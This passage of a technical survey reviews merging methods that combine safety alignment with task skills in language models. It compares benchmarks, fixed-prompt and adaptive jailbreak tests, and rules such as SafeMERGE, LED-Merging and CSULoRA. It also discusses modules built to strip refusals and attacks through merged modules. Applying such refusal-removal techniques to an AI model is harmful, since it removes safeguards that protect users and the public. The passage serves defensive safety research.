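SubSafe-Merge avoids part of this problem by projecting the finished module, which removes any drift into the original subspace regardless of when it occurred. It cannot guarantee independent effects outside that subspace. In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025), adapters for image generation, such as one for an object and one for a style, remained strictly orthogonal when merged, but their effects on the picture were still not separate. In *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025), by contrast,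 merged vision adapters lost significant accuracy as they became less orthogonal. Both results make sense if orthogonality stops the two changes from directly cancelling each other but not from interacting when later layers process them together.

The sensitive directions can also change as the weights change. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) addresses this in the opposite setting, where it keeps safety updates out of a subspace of general skills and recomputes that subspace at regular intervals during training. A one-step merge has no intermediate steps at which to recompute, so a subspace estimated from the base model may be out of date once the task module is added.

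## Experiments that merge safety training with task skill

Projection deletes part of the task module and is meant to protect refusals. Most published experiments only add or average the weights. One such merge makes an unsafe medical model almost perfectly safe, while another makes a chat model answer more harmful requests than before. These results are easier to compare if we know whether each merged model's safe behaviour comes from a separate module or from the model that the task module started from.

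### An alignment vector added to an expert

MergeAlign, the method in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors*, is the unweighted sum described earlier. It starts with the pretrained Llama-3-8B and adds an expert module for medicine or finance and the module from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat version. The researchers also tried coefficients below 1, which gave worse results, but did not try any above 1.

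The researchers measured domain skill as the average score on five tests, and safety as the share of replies that an automatic judge labelled safe. The table gives safety on 659 red-team prompts, which people wrote to provoke harmful answers. For comparison, the researchers applied ORPO, a form of preference training, to the finished experts. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Medical tests | Safe replies, medicine | Financial tests | Safe replies, finance |
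|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained base | 51.6 | 22.6 | 68.9 | 22.6 |
| Expert | 61.4 | 29.7 | 74.5 | 53.0 |
| Chat model | 58.1 | 98.8 | 70.8 | 98.8 |
| Expert after ORPO | 59.8 | 45.8 | 74.1 | 49.6 |
| SLERP merge | 62.2 | 92.3 | 73.2 | 92.4 |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 98.3 | 74.1 | 97.9 |

MergeAlign retained over 99% of the expert's gain in medicine and 93% in finance, along with nearly all of the chat model's safety. A second set of 3,021 prompts, from BeaverTails, distinguishes the models less well because even the pretrained base gave safe replies to 71% of them. The MergeAlign models for medicine and finance each gave safe replies to 99.7%.

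The high retention is partly due to overlap between the modules. The chat model, which had no special medical training, already had 66% of the expert's gain in medicine, and it had 35% of the gain in finance. Averaging over five tests also hides losses. The financial expert raised the score on ConvFinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, from 50.0% to 74.4%, but the merge lowered it to 67.6%. On a test of sentiment in financial phrases, the merge scored 74.3%, well above the expert's 65.6%, probably because the chat model was already good at it (71.0%). So merging did interfere somewhat with the expert's module, and skills from the alignment module made up for it.

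The comparison with ORPO doesn't show that merging works better than careful safety training. The ORPO baseline used LoRA adapters trained on 7,000 examples, while MergeAlign reused Meta's much more extensive alignment training. Swapping the dataset raised the medical expert's BeaverTails score from 81.5% to 86.1%, and updating all the weights raised it to 89.6%, so the baseline had room to improve. The experiment does support merging as a way to reuse another developer's alignment training with little compute.

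The researchers also did not measure over-refusal. In their example, a user asked how to make a walkway slippery. The medical expert listed methods, while the merged model warned that doing so is dangerous. That warning is reasonable, but a model could be just as cautious about ordinary medical questions without scoring lower on the domain tests.

In the table, SLERP gave the chat model full weight in the first and last layers and the expert full weight in the middle layers. When SLERP instead used one weight for all layers, raising the chat model's share from 30% to 70% increased the medical model's safety score from 79.4% to 88.5%, but the financial model's only from 76.2% to 77.0%. Dilution does not explain the financial model's small increase well.

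On the Qwen-2.5 models, the same addition made a coding expert safer with little loss of coding skill, so the earlier failure with the mathematics expert does not extend to the whole model family. The paper suggests that mathematical reasoning is unusually sensitive to weight changes. This would explain the loss of mathematical skill but not the drop in safety. Another possible explanation is that the mathematics module was longer than the coding one, which could be checked by comparing their lengths. Randomly dropping half of the changes with DARE improved the safety and mathematics scores somewhat but did not restore the mathematical skill.

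### Averaging a fine-tuned model with its aligned starting point

In Farn and colleagues' experiments, the safe behaviour comes from the chat model itself, and the merge only scales down the task module. They fine-tuned three chat models with LoRA, using up to 10,000 examples per task and three random seeds. They then tried coefficients from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the best score on held-out task data, without considering safety.

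The table shows five of the twelve combinations. The figure for harmful answers is the percentage of replies to HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, that a classifier labelled harmful. The medical score measures how closely a reply's wording resembles a doctor's (times 100), so it is a poor measure of whether the advice is correct.

| Model and task | Task score: chat model | Fine-tuned | Merged | Harmful answers: chat model | Fine-tuned | Merged |
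|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, reasoning | 61.3 | 67.8 | 69.2 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, medical | 52.4 | 57.1 | 57.4 | 1.2 | 38.9 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, code | 71.6 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 1.2 | 11.7 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 24.2 | 65.9 | 67.0 | 9.1 | 17.9 | 12.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, code | 52.0 | 52.6 | 53.0 | 0.0 | 5.8 | 3.0 |

In these rows the merged model did slightly better on the task than the fine-tuned one, which suggests that fine-tuning had gone further than the task needed. The safety repair was less complete. On Llama, the merge removed 92% of the harmful answers that fine-tuning had added for medical dialogue, but only 54% for reasoning. The repair looks better on another test, AdvBench, where the Llama reasoning model's rate of harmful answers fell from 4.3% to 0.6%.

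Some combinations of model and task left little safety damage to repair. Fine-tuning Qwen on code lowered its rate of harmful answers on HEx-PHI from 9.1% to 8.0%, and tool-use training did little damage to any of the models. The damage did not vary consistently with model size. Smaller Qwen models lost more safety than larger ones, but the larger Gemma model lost more than the smaller one.

Choosing the coefficient by task score alone is risky. The medical Llama model's best SLERP merge scored 57.9 on the task, half a point above the linear merge, but gave harmful answers to 24.3% of the HEx-PHI prompts, compared with 4.1% for the linear merge. Farn and colleagues do not list the coefficients they chose, but SLERP and linear averaging give nearly the same result at equal coefficients, so the most likely explanation is that a larger coefficient scored better on the validation data for SLERP.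 A developer could avoid choosing a much less safe model for a small gain in task score by including harmful prompts in the validation data.

### Between the base model and its chat version

Researchers can also average a pretrained model with its chat version. The only module in this merge is everything the developer taught the model after pretraining, including safety, so a smaller coefficient weakens the safety training along with the rest. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) made such merges in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* to repair calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident but right only 40% of the time has a calibration error of 0.5.

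The experiments merged Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models at coefficients from 0.1 to 0.9, mainly with SLERP. The table shows results for Gemma-3-12B. MMLU-Pro is a hard general-knowledge exam, IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions, and MATH here includes only the hardest problems from that benchmark. ToxiGen uses hateful and neutral statements about minority groups, and a higher score means a safer model. All columns except calibration error are percentages.

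| Coefficient | MMLU-Pro | Calibration error on MMLU-Pro | IFEval | MATH | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.27 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.35 | 55.5 | 48.5 | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 55.1 | 58.2 |
| 1 (chat) | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 86.4 |

At a coefficient of 0.9, the merged model kept 98% of the chat model's gain on both IFEval and MATH, but only 35% of its gain on ToxiGen. At the same coefficient, Qwen2.5-7B lost its entire ToxiGen gain, with its score falling from 82.8% to 58.1%, slightly below the pretrained model's 60.3%. A small reduction in the coefficient can therefore remove a safety behaviour while barely affecting task skill.

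This is weaker evidence about refusals because Hu and colleagues did not test whether the merged models refuse harmful requests. The Gemma score also stays within 0.1 points from 0 to 0.5, which looks more like a model giving the same answer to most items than like a gradual change in toxicity. Their other safety test, WMDP, measures hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and its scores moved by only a few points.

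Hu and colleagues argue that a merge between a base model and its chat version is at least as safe as the base, which anyone can already download, but their figures do not quite support this. All nine Qwen merges scored below the base on ToxiGen, and the merge at 0.7 answered 62.5% of WMDP questions correctly, compared with 60.8% for the base and 58.4% for the chat model. These differences are small. A bigger problem is that a merged model that follows instructions well but no longer refuses harmful requests could be more useful to someone with harmful aims than a base model that mostly continues text.

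Raising the coefficient above 1 did not strengthen alignment. IFEval accuracy was still 75.4% at 1.1 but fell to 10.3% at 2.0, and accuracy on the hardest MATH problems fell from 55.1% to 0.6%.

### Experts that carry misalignment into the merge

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, tested several popular merging methods and found that the merged models inherited the expert models' misalignment along with their skills. Ordinary merging rules don't distinguish desirable weight changes from undesirable ones. The researchers proposed generating synthetic safety and domain data and using both to choose the merge coefficients or other settings, so that safety is treated as another skill to preserve.

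MergeAlign is consistent with this finding, even though it produced a safe model from a merge that included an unsafe expert, because experts can be unsafe for different reasons. Its medical and financial experts came from a pretrained model that had never learned to refuse, and expert training did little to make that model less safe. On the red-team prompts, both experts gave more safe replies than the pretrained model, and on BeaverTails the medical expert gave only slightly fewer (68% against 71%). The experts' modules lacked safety training, and adding the alignment module supplied it. A module trained to stop refusing is different because its weight changes work against the safety already in the model.

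Hammoud and colleagues' remedy requires new optimisation for every merge, as Ma and colleagues point out, and later work mostly tried to avoid this. MergeAlign and averaging with the starting model need no safety data, and rules such as SafeMERGE and LED-Merging treat some layers or weights differently from others. Other researchers studied attacks in which someone deliberately publishes a module that becomes harmful after a merge. Most of this work still measured safety by having a classifier judge replies to a fixed list of prompts.

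### Merging compared with training on mixed data

A developer with access to all the data could skip merging and train one model on everything. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, which has the same main title as a 2024 paper by Aakanksha and colleagues. They started from two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and used ten datasets of preferred and rejected answers. For merging, they sorted the datasets into five groups, such as honesty or harmlessness, and trained one module on each group. For mixing, they trained a single model on the combined data, selected in three ways.

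Their harmlessness score averages the share of safe replies on Salad-Bench and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answers on OR-Bench. These can move in opposite directions, so the table shows them separately for Llama. The last column is the reported overall gain, the mean percentage improvement in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness over the chat model.

| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safe replies (%) | Harmless prompts answered (%) | Overall gain (%) |
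|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 | – |
| Mixed data, hand-set ratio | 59.7 | 54.7 | 92.1 | 35.4 | 3.9 |
| Mixed data, conflicting data filtered out | 60.4 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 | 10.2 |
| Plain average of modules | 59.6 | 57.8 | 91.7 | 41.5 | 7.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 58.8 | 57.3 | 91.4 | 28.3 | 2.8 |
| TIES | 58.8 | 54.3 | 89.1 | 29.1 | 0.5 |
| TSV | 59.3 | 56.2 | 89.4 | 67.8 | 13.0 |

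In the paper's table, only the more elaborate merging rules beat the best data mixture, such as TSV and the paper's own refinement of TSV, which gained 15.0%. Plain averaging, task arithmetic and TIES all trail that mixture, so the paper's conclusion that merging is superior to mixing does not hold for these simpler methods.

TSV's lead comes almost entirely from reduced over-refusal. It gave unsafe replies to 10.6% of the Salad-Bench prompts, more than the original chat model (8.8%) or the best mixture (7.9%). Llama-3-8B-Instruct initially refused so many harmless prompts that any reduction produces a large percentage gain, which outweighs the other scores. If harmlessness were measured by safe replies alone, plain averaging would score 3.3% under the same formula, the best mixture 2.5% and TSV 1.3%. That version is no fairer, because it ignores over-refusal, but it shows how much the ranking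 depends on the scoring.

Merging did better with Mistral. The model merged with TSV gave safe replies to 83.3% of the harmful prompts and answered 78.5% of the harmless ones, compared with 81.9% and 75.3% for the best mixture. Plain averaging scored slightly below the mixture on both measures.

Whether this improves on joint training depends on how well the researchers tuned the mixtures. For the separate modules, they tried four values of a training constant and two learning rates, then kept the best model for each group. They do not report the same search for the mixed-data runs. For the mixture with a hand-set ratio, they tried three ratios, far fewer settings than Xin and colleagues tried in their translation experiments.

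Other results in the paper suggest that the baseline was weak for Llama. Training on two of the ten datasets, those covering helpfulness and harmlessness together, gave an overall gain of 9.7%, more than double the 3.9% from the full hand-set mixture. Training on the helpfulness-and-honesty data first and then on those two datasets gave 13.0%, the same as TSV. The same two recipes lowered Mistral's overall score, by 2.4% and 1.1% respectively. A training recipe that works for one model may thus fail on another. This is a practical argument for merging, because trying another merge takes much less compute than another training run. But the experiment shows only that some merging rules beat three particular mixtures.

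It also provides little evidence about adding a new skill. All five modules were trained on general preference data, and the helpfulness score, which included mathematics and coding tests, changed by less than 4% in every merge.

### One hundred and twenty merges on fixed prompts

SkillSafe-Bench, which Ma and colleagues published in August 2026, tests 120 merged models, covering every combination of three chat models, two modules, four merging rules and five coefficients. One module is a LoRA adapter trained on mathematics. The other is the weight difference between each chat model and a public copy with its refusals removed. Each merge adds one of these modules to a chat model, so the safe behaviour comes from the starting model, as in the experiments of Farn and colleagues.

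Before merging, Qwen2.5-7B answered 19.5% of 400 harmful prompts, Llama-3.1-8B 17.0% and Mistral-7B 48.3%. The table shows the attack success rates (%) after task arithmetic.

| Base and module | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 17.5 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 10.7 |
| Llama, mathematics | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Mistral, mathematics | 51.5 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
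| Qwen, refusals removed | 26.8 | 32.5 | 46.0 | 58.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama, refusals removed | 18.2 | 24.7 | 30.7 | 38.0 | 53.0 |
| Mistral, refusals removed | 50.7 | 57.8 | 59.0 | 62.7 | 65.2 |

The mathematics module is probably close to neutral for safety on Qwen and Llama. It was not trained to refuse requests, and Ma and colleagues trace most of its apparent safety benefit to scoring errors on requests for copyrighted text. The two judges marked about a fifth of the replies to such requests as violations, but the benchmark's official check for verbatim copying found none.

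On Mistral, the same kind of module raised the attack success rate by up to 17 points, about as much as the module with refusals removed. Ma and colleagues' explanation is that almost any change to the weights breaks weak alignment. This fits the results, but Mistral was the only one of the three models that started with weak alignment, and it also differs from the other two in ways unrelated to safety.

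Scores for the four rules were within 3.5 points of one another, and Ma and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from the module, not the merging method. But the experiment was very unlikely to show a difference between the rules because it merged only one module. With a single module, TIES has no opposing signs to resolve, and linear averaging should produce the same model as task arithmetic. Scores for those two still differ by up to 2.6 points, which gives an idea of the noise. The four rules could behave very differently when a safety module and a task module change the same weights in conflicting ways, as they did for refusal and harm grading.

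The paper also does not report mathematics scores for the 60 mathematics merges, so the results show how the mathematics module affected safety but not how much of its skill remained at each coefficient.

### Fixed prompts and adaptive tests

In a fixed-prompt test, the tester asks every model each harmful question once, in the same words. In an adaptive test, the tester adjusts each request to the model, looking for a version it will answer. Ma and colleagues ran both kinds on the same 50 harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

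| Added module and coefficient | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, adaptive | Llama, fixed | Llama, adaptive | Mistral, fixed | Mistral, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 48 | 20 | 22 | 50 | 50 |
| Mathematics, 0.2 | 24 | 38 | 8 | 6 | 54 | 58 |
| Mathematics, 0.6 | 10 | 28 | 6 | 12 | 64 | 54 |
| Mathematics, 1.0 | 12 | 36 | 4 | 10 | 58 | 56 |
| Refusals removed, 0.2 | 30 | 40 | 24 | 30 | 52 | 66 |
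| Refusals removed, 0.6 | 52 | 54 | 30 | 34 | 58 | 68 |
| Refusals removed, 1.0 | 66 | 58 | 42 | 34 | 68 | 60 |

Adaptive testing doubled Qwen's rate of unsafe responses but hardly changed Llama's, although the two look about equally safe on fixed prompts. For the Qwen mathematics merges, the average gap between the two tests was 17 points (95% confidence interval 9 to 25). Excluding the copyright requests widened the gap to 25 points, so the scoring error on those requests does not explain it.

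In several rows, the adaptive rate is lower than the fixed rate. A tester who can change the wording can also leave it alone, so a thorough adaptive test would do at least as well as the plain question. The adaptive rates are therefore lower bounds, and each has a margin of error of up to about 14 points because it is based on 50 requests.

Ma and colleagues had planned to report a general gap between the tests if the average gap exceeded 15 points. It did on Qwen but not on the other two bases, so they openly dropped that plan and concluded instead that fixed-prompt safety does not predict adaptive robustness. To check this more widely, they ran another test on more models, using a fixed set of variations on each request. The table shows the results for each chat model, in per cent, before and after adding a mathematics module at 0.6.

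| Model | Fixed prompts, before | Fixed prompts, after | Varied requests, before | Varied requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 10 | 76 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8 | 14 | 54 | 70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 2 | 64 | 60 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 14 | 16 | 14 |

Gemma had the best score on fixed prompts but one of the worst on varied requests, and it had this weakness before the merge. Most of Qwen2.5-7B's weakness was also present before the merge. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rate rose from 54% before the merge to 70% after it, so merging may have added some vulnerability, although the difference is only eight requests out of 50.

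The tests also rank the models differently. The adaptive test from the earlier table succeeded on 4% of requests to the merged Gemma model but 32% of those to the merged Phi model, the reverse of the order here. A model that resists one test may fail another, so it can be called robust only against the tests it has faced.

Within one base model, the fixed and adaptive rates often move together, so the conclusion that fixed prompts predict nothing about adaptive safety holds only for comparisons between different base models. The rank correlation between the two rates is 0.94 across the seven Qwen models in the earlier table and 0.88 for Llama, but only 0.18 for Mistral, where every rate is high. These correlations come from few models, and the high ones are partly due to the table including modules that remove refusals. Still, they suggest that fixed prompts can show whether a merge has damaged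 a particular model, though not whether that model was safe to begin with.

### The earlier merges in this light

This distinction matters for the averaging results of Farn and colleagues. One of their three models was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model that gave harmful answers to 48% of requests in the adaptive test. On AdvBench, it gave harmful answers to only 0.4% of requests before fine-tuning and about 1% after the reasoning merge. Averaging may well have restored most of the safety that fine-tuning removed, but a determined user could get past the original model's safeguards too. Their conclusion about the repair can stand, as long as nobody treats a low attack success rate as a guarantee of safety.

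MergeAlign's near-perfect scores should be treated with the same caution, but its merges probably do rank above the ORPO models, because the models share a base and the differences are large. Llama-3.1-8B did well in the adaptive test. This is mildly encouraging for MergeAlign, but MergeAlign was tested on a different model, Llama-3-8B, and its refusals come from a module that has to work on top of an expert's weights.

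Merging can also make a model more vulnerable to adaptive attacks, depending on the module. When Ma and colleagues added a coding module to Qwen2.5-7B at 0.6, adaptive attacks succeeded 50% of the time, close to the original model's 48%. A module from a model fine-tuned to refuse less raised the rate to 62%. Testing whether MergeAlign adds vulnerability would require running the same adaptive attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and on the merged medical model. If both fail equally often, the weakness came with the alignment module, but if the merged model fails more often, the expert's weights have interfered with refusals in a way that fixed prompts did not detect.

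## Merging rules designed to protect both behaviours

The merges described so far mostly scale a whole module, so weakening the part that harms refusals also weakens the part that does the mathematics. Several newer rules edit only some of a module's layers, weights or directions. Safe LoRA and CSULoRA edit only the task module and rely on the underlying chat model for refusals. SafeMERGE, LED-Merging, EnchTable and the QR-based merge also use a separate safety module.

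### Choosing layers

Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests each layer of a task module and changes only the layers that fail. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, reuse the test but treat the failing layers differently. The steps for one layer are:

1. Subtract the pretrained model's weights from the chat model's to get the alignment change $V$.
2. Form the matrix $C = VV^\top/\|V\|_F$.
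3. Apply $C$ to the task module's change $\Delta W_t$ and compute $\rho = \cos(\Delta W_t,\, C\Delta W_t)$.
4. If $\rho$ is below a threshold, treat the layer as unsafe. Safe LoRA then replaces $\Delta W_t$ with $C\Delta W_t$. SafeMERGE replaces it with $w\,\Delta W_t + (1-w)\,\Delta W_s$, where $\Delta W_s$ comes from a LoRA adapter trained on harmful prompts with safe answers.

The best thresholds were between 0.65 and 0.75, with $w$ around 0.7 or 0.8. At these settings, SafeMERGE merged 28 or 29 of the 64 adapted matrices in the Llama models and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models. The table shows GSM8K accuracy and the share of HEx-PHI prompts that drew a harmful answer, both in per cent.

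| Model | GSM8K: chat model | Fine-tuned | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE | Harmful: chat model | Fine-tuned | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22.7 | 27.4 | 26.2 | 27.0 | 2.0 | 16.4 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 | 78.2 | 77.9 | 78.5 | 7.9 | 14.7 | 7.1 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 58.4 | 70.1 | 74.4 | 72.9 | 11.5 | 16.8 | 14.8 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.6 | 77.0 | 78.1 | 78.4 | 13.2 | 17.3 | 14.4 | 10.3 |

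SafeMERGE kept nearly all of the mathematical ability, and on three of the four models it was safer than the original chat model. It used extra safety training that Safe LoRA did not have, so its lead over Safe LoRA is weak evidence that the test picks the right layers. Merging the same number of randomly chosen layers would be a useful control.

When Djuhera and colleagues chose layers by Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity, GSM8K accuracy fell to 42.1% on Llama-3.1 and 45.3% on Qwen2. Both are well below the accuracy of the unmodified chat models, so something besides the choice of layers may have gone wrong in those runs.

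The test also gives a change and its exact opposite the same value of $\rho$. Multiplying by $C$ stretches a change along the alignment directions but never reverses it, so $\rho$ is never negative. Take the safety change from the earlier example, with 3 and 1 on the diagonal. A module that undoes it completely has $\rho = 0.96$ and passes as safe at a threshold of 0.7, while the task change from the same example, with rows $(1, 0)$ and $(2, 2)$, has $\rho = 0.60$ and fails. The test therefore cannot detect opposition to the safety direction, although Djuhera and colleagues describe the flagged layers as orthogonal or opposed to it. This matters little for their own modules, which lost safety as a side effect of ordinary fine-tuning, but it would matter for a public module that someone had trained to stop refusing.

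### Choosing individual weights

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, work at a finer scale. They blame interference on rules that judge a weight's importance by the size of its change, and on modules that change the same important weights. (They write of neurons, but their masks apply to single weights.) Their rule starts from the pretrained model and has these steps:

1. **Locate.** Run example questions and answers for each behaviour, and score every weight by the average of $|\theta_j\,\partial L/\partial\theta_j|$, which estimates how much the loss depends on it. Do this in both the fine-tuned model and the base model, and list the top-scoring share in each.
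2. **Elect.** For each module, keep only the weights that are on both lists.
3. **Disjoin.** Drop every weight that two or more modules have elected.
4. Add each module's remaining changes to the base, multiplied by its coefficient.

In the three-weight toy model, suppose the safety module elects the first two weights and the task module elects the last two. The second weight is contested, so it returns to its base value, and with coefficients of 1 the merged change is $(0.8, 0, 0.1)$. TIES would give a contested weight to the larger change, while LED-Merging gives it to neither module. (As printed, the formula for disjoining removes nothing when there are only two modules, but the step clearly had an effect in their two-module merges.)

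The table shows results, in per cent, for their merge of a Mistral-7B chat model with a mathematics expert. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests, and MATH has harder problems than GSM8K.

| Model | HarmBench attacks succeeding | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 54.8 | 50.2 | 9.7 |
| Mathematics expert | 46.0 | 75.4 | 27.3 |
| Task arithmetic | 55.8 | 60.9 | 15.1 |
| TIES | 62.0 | 59.2 | 13.5 |
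| LED-Merging without disjoining | 63.0 | 72.9 | 23.2 |
| LED-Merging | 16.0 | 50.3 | 14.2 |

Disjoining made the model much safer, but it also lowered the merged model's GSM8K score by 22.6 points, to no better than the chat model's. The safety score is strange too, because the merged model answered far fewer harmful requests than either of its parents. Ma, Liu and colleagues read this as strengthened safety, but the merge may instead have damaged the model's ability to respond to many kinds of requests. They could check this by measuring over-refusal.

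The sweep over settings adds to the doubt that the refusals came from the safety module. The lowest attack success rate, 7.8%, came from electing weights from only the top tenth of the safety module's list. GSM8K accuracy at that setting was 42.4%, below the chat model's. If the safety module had produced the refusals, using less of it should not have given the lowest attack success rate.

On Llama-3-8B, merging chat, mathematics and coding models with LED-Merging gave a HarmBench rate of 20.8%, about the same as the chat model's 21.5%. GSM8K accuracy was 52.4%, compared with 81.1% for the chat model and 79.0% for the mathematics expert. The paper's abstract gives that 52.4% as an example of preserving 95% of performance, but it is only about 65% of either model's score. Model Stock, which averages weights layer by layer without identifying safety weights, reached 23.3% on HarmBench and 52.9%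 on GSM8K. LED-Merging had a clearer lead on a second safety test, SORRY-Bench (10.4% against 17.8%).

### Scaling the safety vector

EnchTable, from Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, leaves the task expert alone and adjusts how much of the safety vector to add in each layer. To make the safety vector $\tau_s$, they fine-tune a chat model on harmful answers, using a linearised version of the model, and subtract the result from the original chat model. The merge then goes as follows:

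1. Multiply $\tau_s$ by $\beta\,\|\tau_t\|/\|\tau_s\|$. With their default of $\beta = 0.1$, it becomes a tenth as long as the task vector.
2. In each layer, take the singular value decomposition of both vectors. Keep the stronger half of the directions from each, and place the output directions side by side in $U$, the input directions in $V$ and the singular values in $\Sigma$.
3. Compute the interference score $s = \|(U^\top U - I)\,\Sigma\,(V^\top V - I)\|_1$.
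4. Multiply that layer of the rescaled safety vector by $e^{-s}$ and add it to the expert.

The score is easier to follow when each module has a single direction in the layer. Let $a$ be the cosine between their output directions, $b$ the cosine between their input directions, and $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_t$ their singular values. Taking the norm as the sum of absolute entries,

$$s = |ab|\,(\sigma_s + \sigma_t).$$

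If the modules respond to perpendicular inputs, $b$ is zero and the safety vector keeps its full size, even when both modules write to the same output direction. With $a = b = 0.5$ and singular values of 1 and 3, the score is 1 and the layer keeps 37% of its safety change. Like the test in SafeMERGE, the score doesn't depend on sign, so two modules that make the same change score as high as two that cancel. The rule therefore also shrinks the safety vector where the task module already pushes in the same direction.

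On a coding expert built from Llama-3-8B, applying the method to the attention layers cut unsafe replies from 80.2% to 2.9% and lowered the coding score from 67.4% to 63.2%. When Wu and colleagues added the same safety vector without steps 1 to 4, both coding scores did not change and 80.6% of replies were unsafe, so the unscaled vector seems to have been too small to have any effect.

In that test, the improvement from EnchTable's scaling must have come from step 1 making the safety vector longer, because the factor $e^{-s}$ can only shrink a vector. Wu and colleagues instead present step 1 as protection against a safety vector that is too long. The test also gives no evidence that the interference score helps, because it removed both kinds of scaling together.

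The length of the safety vector has to be chosen carefully. On the coding expert, the unsafe rate stayed below the chat model's 3% only when $\beta$ was between about 0.10 and 0.14. It rose again above that range, perhaps because a long safety vector disrupts the model in other ways.

### Hard removal and soft attenuation

Safe LoRA's matrix $C$ is not strictly a projection, although the method is usually called a hard projection. A projection leaves a change already inside the subspace unaltered, whereas $C$ weights each direction by its squared singular value and grows with the length of $V$. The replaced layer can therefore be much longer or shorter than the original.

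Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, use true projections but turn the outside part down instead of deleting it. They take the strongest output and input directions of the alignment change, enough to cover 95% of its squared length. These split each layer of the adapter into four blocks, depending on whether the change lies inside the subspace on the output side, the input side, both or neither. CSULoRA keeps the block that is inside on both sides and finds the new change $X$ that minimises

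$$\tfrac12\|X - \Delta W\|_F^2 + \tfrac12\sum_b \lambda_b\,\|X_b\|_F^2 ,$$

where the sum runs over the other three blocks. The blocks are perpendicular, so each can be solved separately. Setting the derivative to zero gives $X_b - \Delta W_b + \lambda_b X_b = 0$, and so

$$X_b = \frac{\Delta W_b}{1+\lambda_b}, \qquad \lambda_b = \frac{E_b}{E_{\text{in}} + 0.05\,E}.$$

$E_b$ is the squared length of the block, $E_{\text{in}}$ is the squared length of the protected block, and $E$ is the squared length of the whole layer. The last step compresses the result to the adapter's original rank.

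The earlier task change had rows $(1, 0)$ and $(2, 2)$. If the subspace contains only the first output and input directions, hard projection and CSULoRA both keep the 1. Hard projection deletes both 2s, while CSULoRA reduces each to 0.53. If nearly all of a layer's change lies in one block outside the subspace, that block keeps only 1/21 of its size under CSULoRA. Soft attenuation therefore comes close to hard removal for modules that lie mostly outside the subspace.

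SubSafe-Merge, from the section on safety directions, would delete the 1 and keep both 2s. Rules like CSULoRA therefore protect safety by keeping what lies in the safety subspace, while rules like SubSafe-Merge do so by removing it. The two methods estimate that subspace differently. SubSafe-Merge looks for a few directions that control refusal, while CSULoRA uses most of what alignment training changed. Even so, the two explanations seem unlikely to both be right. A simpler possibility is that CSULoRA works by shrinking the adapter, which brings the model back towards the chat version. Scaling the whole adapter by a single number, chosen to match the length CSULoRA gives it, would test this.

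Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained adapters on 19,000 instruction-following examples mixed with 1,000 harmful ones. On Llama-3.2-3B, this raised the instruction-following score from 73.6% to 83.0% and the attack success rate from 2.7% to 60.6%. CSULoRA reduced the attack success rate to 1.7% and kept 60% of the gain in instruction-following, while Safe LoRA left the attack success rate at 62.1%. On Gemma-3-4B, the two methods were much closer. CSULoRA had an attack success rate of 1.4% and an instruction-following score of 85.8%, compared with 4.0% and 85.1% for Safe LoRA.

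Safe LoRA changes only the layers that fail its test, while CSULoRA changes all of them, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of soft versus hard removal. Safe LoRA may have failed on Llama just because its threshold left too many layers unchanged. The safety measure is also crude. It searches replies for typical refusal phrases, so a harmful answer that opens with "as an AI language model" can count as a refusal.

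The merge step in *Jailbreak to Protect* (Ham, Jang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct comparison, because it has a dial that runs from no removal to complete removal. It also reverses the priority, protecting the user's task adapter and editing the safety adapter to fit around it:

1. Write the task adapter as $W_t = B_tA_t$ and apply a QR decomposition to $B_t$. This gives a matrix $Q$ whose perpendicular columns span the output directions that the task adapter can change.
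2. Remove a share $\alpha$ of the safety adapter's overlap with those directions: $\tilde W_s = (I - \alpha\,QQ^\top)\,W_s$.
3. Add the average of the two adapters, $\tfrac12(W_t + \tilde W_s)$, to the chat model.

The table shows the results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in per cent.

| Removal strength $\alpha$ | Harmful answers | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 74.0 |
| 0.1 | 8.4 | 77.5 |
| 0.3 | 9.5 | 75.8 |
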